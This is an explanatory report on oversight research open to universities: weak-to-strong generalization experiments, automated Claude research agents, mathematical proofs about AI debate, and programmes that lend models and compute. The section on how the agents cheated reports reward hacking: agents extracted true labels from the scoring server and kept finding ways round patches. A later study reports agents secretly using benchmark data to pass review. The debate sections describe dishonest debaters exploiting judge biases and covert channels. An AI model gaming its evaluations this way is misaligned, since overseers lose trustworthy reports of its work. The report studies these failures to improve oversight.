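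Burns and colleagues introduced this design in a 2023 study at OpenAI, training three models for each comparison. The teacher is a small model that learns the task from true answers and then labels new examples. The student is a larger model that learns only from those labels. Another copy of the larger model learns from true answers, and its performance is the ceiling used to calculate the PGR.

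A student can beat its teacher because its original training has already covered much of what the task requires. Suppose the task is to mark answers to school science questions, and the teacher marks 30% of them wrongly. The student is a larger model trained on a lot of science text, so the labels mainly have to show it what the task is. The teacher's mistakes come from gaps in knowledge that the student doesn't share, which makes them harder to learn than the correct answers. With unlimited labels, though, the student would learn the mistakes too and copy the teacher exactly, for a PGR of 0.

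The design suits a small budget because only the gap between the two models has to resemble the future gap between people and the more capable systems they supervise. At the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier, training a 4-billion-parameter student in full takes about 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. The experiment needs no human judges or reinforcement learning. The student also can't hack its judge, because it never writes anything for the teacher to assess. This keeps the runs simple but leaves out judge hacking, which caused most of the problems in debate training.

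Weak-to-strong generalization is meant to get more out of poor labels. Burns and colleagues call it complementary to debate and amplification, which are meant to produce better labels.

### OpenAI's results

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
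|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
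| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last task matters most for oversight because companies train such a predictor, called a reward model, on human ratings and then use its scores to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues took the low figure as a sign that training on human ratings alone will probably work badly for superhuman models. They did not train a chatbot against their reward models, so the study can't show whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay accurate when a chatbot is trained to maximize its scores. Outsiders can't repeat this part exactly because the ratings are OpenAI's own.

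Burns and colleagues also gathered some evidence on the two doubts they had raised about their stand-ins. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although both were trained to imitate their teachers. This is encouraging only if human mistakes are equally hard for future models to copy. They may not be, because those models will have been trained on far more human writing than today's students have been on their teachers' output.

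Burns and colleagues also tested how much it mattered that students had already seen human-level work. They had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, teach a newer image model originally trained without labels, and the student still did much better than its teacher. A university could repeat that test with public models. It could also try another check they suggest, in which children of about eight or nine label the examples, to see whether the results resemble those from a small-model teacher.

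### What the open replications could test

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments in 2024 with open-weight models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student on 25 datasets. On four datasets, the teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student outperformed the teacher on all of the other 21.

The team then tested OpenAI's confidence method, which replaces the teacher's label with a blend:

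target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict counts as 1 if its current estimate is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. Suppose α is 0.5, the teacher gives an answer a 40% chance of being correct, and the student's estimate is above the threshold. The target is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so training pulls the student towards accepting an answer that the teacher would have rejected.

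This beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Neither training a fresh student on the first student's answers nor dropping the labels that fitted worst with the student's internal activity brought consistent improvement.

EleutherAI's result is consistent with OpenAI's, because the confidence method had also done little for OpenAI's smaller students. EleutherAI estimated where its own pair would fall in OpenAI's results, assuming that training computation grows with the square of a model's size and that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. OpenAI had seen little benefit from the method at that point. By the same rule, Llama took about 250 times as much computation to train as Qwen. EleutherAI therefore confirmed the basic effect but could not test OpenAI's largest gain, which needed a much wider gap. Using the 70-billion-parameter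 Llama 3 as the student would widen the gap to nearly 20,000-fold.

Some of the theory needs hardly any computing power. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that students can outperform their teachers in certain simple networks, and checks the proof on synthetic data and on MNIST, the handwritten digits from the first debate experiment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about tasks where the model predicts a quantity,

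student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. Anyone can measure the disagreement without knowing the true answers, which would be very useful for real oversight. But relying on this bound requires knowing that its assumptions hold, and a student that has misunderstood the task will also disagree with its teacher by a large amount.

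### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A supervisor can often pay for some better labels. The shopkeeper from the first section could rate most of the programs herself and hire a programmer to check a few. Mallen and Belrose (2024), working at EleutherAI, looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between lower-quality and higher-quality labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They used the same pair of models for most of their experiments.

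Mallen and Belrose set the price of a correct label at $1 and the price of a label from the small model at $0.10, and tried budgets from $16 to $8,192. The dollars are notional, and they expect a good label on the tasks they have in mind to cost far more than one real dollar. The student trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. In a variant, the prompt also contained two worked examples. The table gives average accuracy on three datasets.

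| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | All |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | None |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes, including a quantity-dominant one and a quality-dominant one. A supervisor with $65 is in the quantity-dominant regime. She can buy 65 correct labels or 650 weak ones, and the weak labels are the better purchase because 65 labels are too few for the student to learn the task. A supervisor with $4,097 is in the quality-dominant regime. She can buy about 4,000 correct labels, from which the student can learn nearly everything it is able to, and weak labels would only add mistakes.

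The mixed regime lies between them. With $257, the best mix has nine weak labels for every correct one, or roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. By then the student has learned most of what it can from weak labels, so each further dollar helps more when spent on correct ones. The boundaries are approximate. Averaged over five datasets, the switch to correct labels alone came at about $1,024, but a mix was still better at that budget for the three datasets in the table.

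Larger students needed fewer labels. On exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but they elicited most of the knowledge in Llama 3 70B. Mallen and Belrose also trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum the service accepted, so they did not find a budget at which weak labels would have helped.

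The result for GPT-4o-mini, which was trained through a commercial service, is hard to interpret. The service did not let the researchers stop training early, so they changed how they trained the Llama models to match it. They still couldn't tell whether GPT-4o-mini did so well because of its size, its earlier training or something in the service. Few open-weight models differ only in size, so access to one more model did not give them a third data point that isolated the effect of size.

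The study covers only yes-or-no questions, and its benchmarks contain too many errors to measure accuracy above 99%. An overseer looking for rare security holes in software would care most about that last percentage point.

### Claude agents in the researchers' place

People devised all these methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports what happened when agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ones. The team did part of the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers.

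Wen and colleagues, at a frontier laboratory, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, models that would fit on one graphics card. They picked this pair because the gap between the two was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. OpenAI had recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

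Two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel. Each could write code and train models in its own workspace, and could read the others' findings. The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had reached 0.97. Computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

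Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The experiment shows that agents can make a lot of progress on this problem for the price of a modest research grant, but not how far two people would have got with 800 hours and the same freedom.

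One of the agents' simple methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. A more complicated method reached 0.93. A verdict on two replies should not depend on which comes first, so this method adjusted the student, without using labels, until its verdicts were confident and unaffected by the order. It also averaged 16 trained copies of the student, which usually improves accuracy by itself, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with the teacher.

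The agents did best when each began with a different, loosely worded suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human result. A fixed sequence of steps made them perform worse, because it led them to start full training runs before trying a test that needed little compute.

### How the agents cheated

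The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which language model had written each solution and which models tended to be right.
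- Some agents trained the student with many random starting points, kept the copy that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.
- Some extracted true labels from the scoring server. An agent can change its prediction on a single example and leave all the others alone. If the PGR rises, the new label is right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

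Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the company's staff found and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues patched the set-up, but the agents found new ways round it. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Unlimited scoring inflates even an honest agent's results. If the agent tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one that scores best, part of that method's lead is luck on that particular test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The true figure for new examples of the same kind is therefore probably below 0.97, but they can't say by how much.

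### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Results on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It depended heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

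The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a point, small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full study, it had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Nobody has reported a trial of the 0.97 method at that scale. The method that was tried depends on the model's own preferences, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet's poorly and that a better way of asking might have worked.

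Results from small pairs can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would with larger models. This method worked on a 4-billion-parameter student but had no measurable effect on a production model, while OpenAI's confidence method brought its largest gains across gaps that EleutherAI's models couldn't reproduce. Wen and colleagues add that the agents mostly failed with ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt, possibly because the student was too weak for them. Researchers who searched only with small models would discard such ideas before anyone tried them on a large one.

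### The frontier model as a research instrument

Anthropic could have run the search on its own models but chose small open-weight ones, which is good evidence that universities have access to nearly all the models they need to study. The company has published the code and data, so an outside group could repeat everything except the trial on Sonnet 4. But the search depended on a frontier model to do the work of a research team. Groups that can't afford such agents can study the same small models but will try far fewer ideas.

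Frontier models can also stand in for expensive human experts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert critic. Ye was at Stanford University and in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Benton was at Anthropic. Using the expert's scores directly as Qwen's reward took on the order of 100,000 scores. A person spending five minutes on each story would need more than 8,000 hours to provide that many.

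Ye and Benton therefore trained a second copy of Qwen to imitate the expert's written criticism, used it to reward the storyteller, and updated it with fresh criticism as the stories changed. This recovered about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert verdicts, while an untrained copy of Qwen in the same role recovered 8%. However, the study measured success by the expert model's own score, so a story counted as good if Claude Opus rated it highly. In the other half of the study, the student was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights Anthropic does not release.

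A commercial interface is enough for both uses, and the main limit is money. At the April study's average of $22 an hour, running one agent for 100 hours would cost $2,200, though a group with its own graphics cards would save part of that. Running nine agents for five days would use up many university groups' annual budget. An open-weight model could also do the searching. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag behind frontier models by about four months on average. If that holds for this kind of work, they should by now be roughly as capable as the agents in the April study. But the estimate comes from general benchmarks, and running experiments for days without help may depend on other abilities.

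Withdrawal of the commercial model does less damage here than in a debate experiment. Once an agent has found a method, the method exists as code that anyone can run on open-weight models without the agent. Other researchers can't reproduce the search, including how many failures came before the success, unless the group keeps the logs.

Human advice may also matter less than expected. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* described agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that trained models to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by secretly using benchmark data in methods that had to pass an automated review. The study covered only faults that existing benchmarks can measure, and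 it cites a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where people can't reliably spot their errors.

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in such research to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game. Universities are reasonably well placed to do that work. A group could apply the published methods to new datasets and other pairs of open-weight models, keep the true labels off any server the agents can reach, and score each method once, at the end. With training runs of under two hours, the group could test one of the simpler methods on ten new datasets within a few days.

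## Proofs about debate that need no model

Researchers can settle some questions about debate with mathematical proofs. They describe the debaters and the judge as players in a game, then prove what happens when everyone plays as well as possible. This takes no model or computing power, so universities don't need better equipment to do it.

### Disputing a sum by halves

Suppose a judge wants the total of eight numbers, 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5, but has no time to add them up. The true total is 44. One debater, Alice, claims it is 45, and the other, Bob, disputes this.

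1. Alice must give a total for each half. She says 23 for the first four numbers and 22 for the last four, and the judge checks that these add up to 45.
2. Bob knows that the last four make 21, so he disputes that half. Alice splits it into 8 for the first pair and 14 for the second. The judge checks that these make 22.
3. Bob disputes the 14. Alice says the two numbers are 8 and 6, and the judge checks that sum too.
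4. Bob disputes the 6. The judge looks at the last number, sees a 5 and rules against Alice.

The judge has done three additions and looked up one number, instead of seven additions. Doubling the list requires only one more addition, so for 1,048,576 numbers the judge needs 20 additions and one look-up.

Alice can't avoid being caught by choosing her false halves more cleverly, because if a total is false and her two halves add up to it, at least one half is also false. Bob can keep picking a false half until he reaches a single number. If every number Alice gives is true, Bob loses whichever halves he picks. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge does some additions and subtractions, then tests one number.

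### How far the method reaches

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2018. It concerns judges who work in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. By checking a single model's answer, such a judge can handle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE, the class of all questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

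The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer in a polynomial number of turns. Alice's claim is true if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … for which H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, x₀ and x₂ are Alice's statements, x₁ is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice wins. For example, the question might be whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Two perfect debaters can settle it by playing one game, and the judge only needs to count the score.

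The proof is only a few lines long and relies on a textbook result. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and don't expect trained models to answer everything in that class. Optimal play also requires Bob to always know which half is wrong, which could take unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Without that power, Bob is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. These came up in OpenAI's debates between people, where the honest side could not locate the flaw in them. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had no remedy for such arguments.

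Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. Bob can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method would let him find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If Alice keeps splitting whichever range he picks, he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach the factor. Here he could show the judge the test result instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

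The judge can't solve this by deciding in advance who wins when nobody finds a flaw. If Alice wins by default, she can win with a false argument, and if Bob does, he can defeat a true one by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check, and the other, Bob, can stop her at any step. Bob no longer has to search a large claim for a hidden flaw, so both debaters need only a realistic amount of computing power.

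Some steps depend on human judgement, and people don't always give the same answer, so Alice states how likely a person is to say yes. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge collects many human answers to that one question and compares the share of yeses with her figure.

The proof assumes that a small change in these probabilities changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol and its guarantee that, under this assumption, an honest Alice defending a true claim wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever Bob does. The number of human answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K and runs into the millions even when K is 1. Theorists often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so a practical version might need far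 fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The main drawback is the length of the argument. A forum post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains that an argument may be short enough for one AI system to give to another but far too long to write out in steps a person can check. For a computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

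### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts. Alice, the prover, splits her claim, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither debater can find a mistake, Bob wins.

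In the prime number example, Bob could give each range a 50% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can only guess which probability is too low and gains nothing on average.

An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice always wins if she splits the claim into parts she can answer herself and the split is stable, meaning that small changes in the parts' probabilities have little effect on the probability of the whole claim. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps and all of them must be right. Bob can call each step 99.9% likely, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely if mistakes are independent. Alice would struggle to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. If only most of the steps had to be right, the same estimates would not weaken her argument.

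Some true claims may have no stable argument, and Alice loses when she defends them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. The guarantee against dishonesty also holds only on average across questions. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof constructs his strategy by having a fixed Alice play repeatedly against herself, but in training both debaters would keep changing.

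### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both of those weaknesses for the same kinds of problem. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but now she says which parts are true, and everyone has agreed beforehand how the parts combine. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

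Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so checking one at random would reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50, a single wrong paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can object to the 50-paper argument, and Alice then loses at once.

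Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each part gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the parts. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

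Bob picks each part with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her mistakes weigh at least 1, so he hits one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If the debate splits claims d times before a person judges the last part, then

chance of catching a false claim ≥ 1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three splits, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises that chance to 95%, with one human judgement per debate. Checking every part would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements.

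Bob never needs to know which part is false. Following the rules is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Alice still has to find a way to split the claim that gives a low ρ, and a true claim still loses if all its arguments are delicate.

Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can only ask people questions needs at least roughly ρᵈ human judgements to succeed. Using fewer would require some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers. In classical proofs of this type, the protocol uses the judge's program code, which seems implausible with a human judge.

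### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much work the judge must do in an ideal debate. It defines Debate Query Complexity (DQC) as the minimum number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a computation has s steps, each combining two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's directions, then Alice's result at that step and the two results it depends on:

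DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits. About 20 of these only tell the judge where to look, so the judge makes just one small check. When the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, any judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read lowers this minimum very little. A judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra information fixed in advance for each length of question.

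The count is so low because the debaters have unlimited computing power, which lets Bob find the wrong step. The previous example needed 190 judgements because it did not assume this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models show the same scaling. A group with an API account could start testing this by giving the judge only the disputed step and using longer and longer arguments.

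### Judges who make the same mistake every time

These proofs allow for some variation in human answers, but they don't protect against a judge who consistently gets certain questions wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

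Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all three misjudge the same questions. A dishonest debater can also exploit such errors, because she decides where to put the lie. Even if a judge is wrong about only one question in a thousand, a debater who can build every false argument around that question may win nearly every time. Training against a fixed judge gives a model many chances to discover such weaknesses.

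There is evidence that people make systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined judges' written explanations of their verdicts in debates about stories. In 196 cases, one debater had used an argument designed to exploit a bias, and the judge sided with that debater in 121 of them (62%). Judges seemed to do better when they relied on physical evidence, though the numbers were small.

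Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates that didn't split claims into parts, so their results don't show whether a jury would protect a protocol that splits them.

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. Holland and colleagues show this for doubly-efficient debate, where the judge must tolerate small differences between Alice's probabilities and the true ones. When K is 1, Alice can say 0.701 instead of 0.700 without being caught. A pattern of such deviations can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the amount grows with the number of steps. Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob also look for persistent deviations across many steps, which would limit this particular channel.

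### Who wrote the proofs

| Work | Authors at universities | Authors at companies or public institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | None | All three, at OpenAI |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025, revised 2026 | Chen (Berkeley); Li and Xun (University of Texas at Austin) | Brown-Cohen and Piliouras (Google DeepMind); Irving (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Debate Query Complexity, 2026 | Newman (Haifa); Szegedy (Rutgers) | Brown-Cohen and Piliouras (Google DeepMind); Irving and Marshall (UK AI Security Institute) |
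| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026 | Li and Xun (University of Texas at Austin); Chen (Berkeley) | Brown-Cohen (Google DeepMind) |
| Holland and colleagues, 2026 | None | All three, at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency |

University researchers have both corrected and extended this work. The first version of the prover-estimator paper came from Google DeepMind and the UK institute, and its main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and three months after the revised version appeared, they published the stronger protocol with Brown-Cohen. Still, Brown-Cohen is an author of all the later protocols, so having collaborators at a laboratory may matter here even though access to its models doesn't.

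University researchers have also studied debate without a laboratory. Kovařík and Carey (2019) developed a mathematical model of debate at Oxford and the Czech Technical University in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They warned about biased judges and about collusion between debaters. If both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, each gains by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes.

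### What still needs an experiment

The lower bound of Li and colleagues applies to debaters of any strength, so nobody needs to spend money looking for rules that beat it under the same assumptions. A null result with weak models, by contrast, leaves open whether stronger ones would do better. Proofs can also show which assumption a protocol depends on, and so what an experiment should measure.

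Stability is one such assumption. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the example of published papers, but they don't measure how often real questions have arguments with a low ρ. A university could take questions with known answers, have people or an open-weight model split them into parts, and calculate ρ for each. A stronger model might find better ways of splitting them, so a high ρ would be less conclusive than a low one. Measuring judge error requires experiments with people, which should record which questions judges get wrong as well as how many, since a dishonest debater can choose among the questions.

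The theorems also describe the best strategies but don't show that training will find them. For example, Alice may gain nothing from an honest split until Bob has learned to catch false splits. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is the best strategy against any opponent, but they trained no models.

An outside group could test this part cheaply by training small open-weight models to debate sums by repeatedly splitting them in half. A few lines of code could judge the debates without making errors for the models to exploit, and the group would know the true total of every part. The proof guarantees that honest play wins this game, so if the models still learned to lie, the group would know to look for the fault in the training.

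## Programmes that lend models and computing power

Training small models to debate arithmetic problems takes little more than one graphics card. For larger experiments, a university group has to buy or borrow access to models and hardware. Companies, non-profits and governments lend both, but the programme that reaches the most people is of little use for oversight experiments.

### Free ChatGPT accounts

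OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in July 2026, promising free access to 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). Each approved researcher could invite four collaborators from the same institution. By 10 August OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and it decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery. If every winning team used all five seats, only about 2,000 teams would get in, or 15% of those that applied.

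In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers. It added 50,000 first-come, first-served grants, each giving ChatGPT Plus to the recipient and up to two collaborators. The July grants had been worth about as much as a ChatGPT Pro subscription, or $200 a month according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab*. Plus is a cheaper plan with lower limits, so new recipients get less than the July recipients did.

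Neither version lets a program send the prompts, which most debate experiments need. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers* reported OpenAI's clarification that the programme does not include API credits, and the November grants consist only of Plus seats. A researcher would have to paste every speech into a chat window. In the format that Carro and colleagues used, a debate has six speeches, so 100 debates would take 600 messages before any judging. That is tedious but possible, and Michael and colleagues ran only 87 debates with GPT-4. Collecting 75,000 judgments this way would not be feasible. The chat window also doesn't show word probabilities, which Khan and colleagues used to choose between drafts.

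Sandwiching experiments suit a chat window better, since the non-experts only have to talk to the model. But the free seats are for researchers and their academic collaborators, so a group can't give them to 200 paid participants. Three seats would be enough for a pilot in which team members question the model about subjects they don't know.

The eligibility rules also exclude many of the people oversight research needs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers, so doctoral students can't submit their own applications. Applicants must also have published in the natural sciences, engineering, computer science or mathematics in the past three years. Psychology, economics, political science and law are not eligible fields, although Irving and Askell wanted people from those fields to run debate experiments.

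Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have been the most useful part of the July offer for a group that already had hardware. It could help write and debug the software for experiments on open-weight models.

### A thousand dollars of API credit

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is smaller but fits debate experiments much better. It gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year on any of OpenAI's publicly available models, and lists alignment among the topics it wants to support. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, people at universities, other research organisations and non-profits can apply. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and then takes four to six weeks to issue the credits, so a researcher who just misses a review could wait more than four months.

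Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme for research on AI safety and alignment. Successful applicants normally get $1,000 in credits for the company's standard models, and in rare cases more. Anthropic reviews applications monthly. It sometimes receives thousands in a week and does not reply to applicants it turns down.

The costs of earlier experiments give an idea of how far $1,000 would go.

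| Experiment | Approximate cost | What $1,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus pair debating logic puzzles (Elasky and colleagues) | $184, without the original solutions | Five repetitions |
| Tree of solutions, critiques and replies (Arcadia Alignment) | $500 per question | Two questions |
| One agent searching for training methods (Wen and colleagues) | $22 an hour | 45 hours |
| Debates on nine tasks (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | $10,000, at a fifth of a cent per call | A tenth of the study |

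A single grant is enough for a careful test of the smallest useful debate that Elasky and colleagues found (one solution, one critique and one verdict), but not for a large comparison of protocols. Failed runs and early trials also use up credit, and a group that spends half its grant on refining prompts may have too little left for a large enough sample. Researchers can't use either company's credits to pay another company to train an open-weight model, so the credits don't help with the $250 training runs described earlier.

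Recipients must also follow the companies' usage policies. Anthropic does not exempt researchers in the programme, and takes action against an account when its prompts break the rules too often. Most debate experiments should not trigger this, since arguing for the wrong answer to an algebra problem is harmless, but an experiment might trigger it if a model hides security holes in a program to test whether a judge finds them. OpenAI lets researchers appeal suspensions they think are mistaken.

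### Borrowed graphics cards

Researchers need open-weight models and GPU time to train debaters against a judge of their choice. The main public source of GPU time in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with equipment, models and data from government bodies, universities and companies, rather than relying on one large computer.

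FedScoop reported at the launch that Nvidia was contributing $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. The full $1 million would have paid for about 100 studies as large as the 2024 debate experiment at Google DeepMind.

UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, recommends the pilot for training jobs that need hundreds of H100s or A100s (an older Nvidia GPU). A group with that many GPUs could adjust every parameter of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model discussed earlier, which takes at least 47 H100s. The guide also lists OpenAI and Anthropic API credits among the pilot's resources.

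The pilot accepted proposals from researchers in the United States at universities, non-profits, public agencies and start-ups. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes monthly reviews and 12-month projects. Monthly reviews make the wait much shorter than for most research grants, but a year may be short for a first attempt at debate training, given how much trial and error Kenton and colleagues needed.

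The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported in September that NAIRR was becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. The award pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination, but not for extra GPUs. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or about 360 a year across every field that uses AI, so an oversight group competes with researchers in medicine, materials and fusion.

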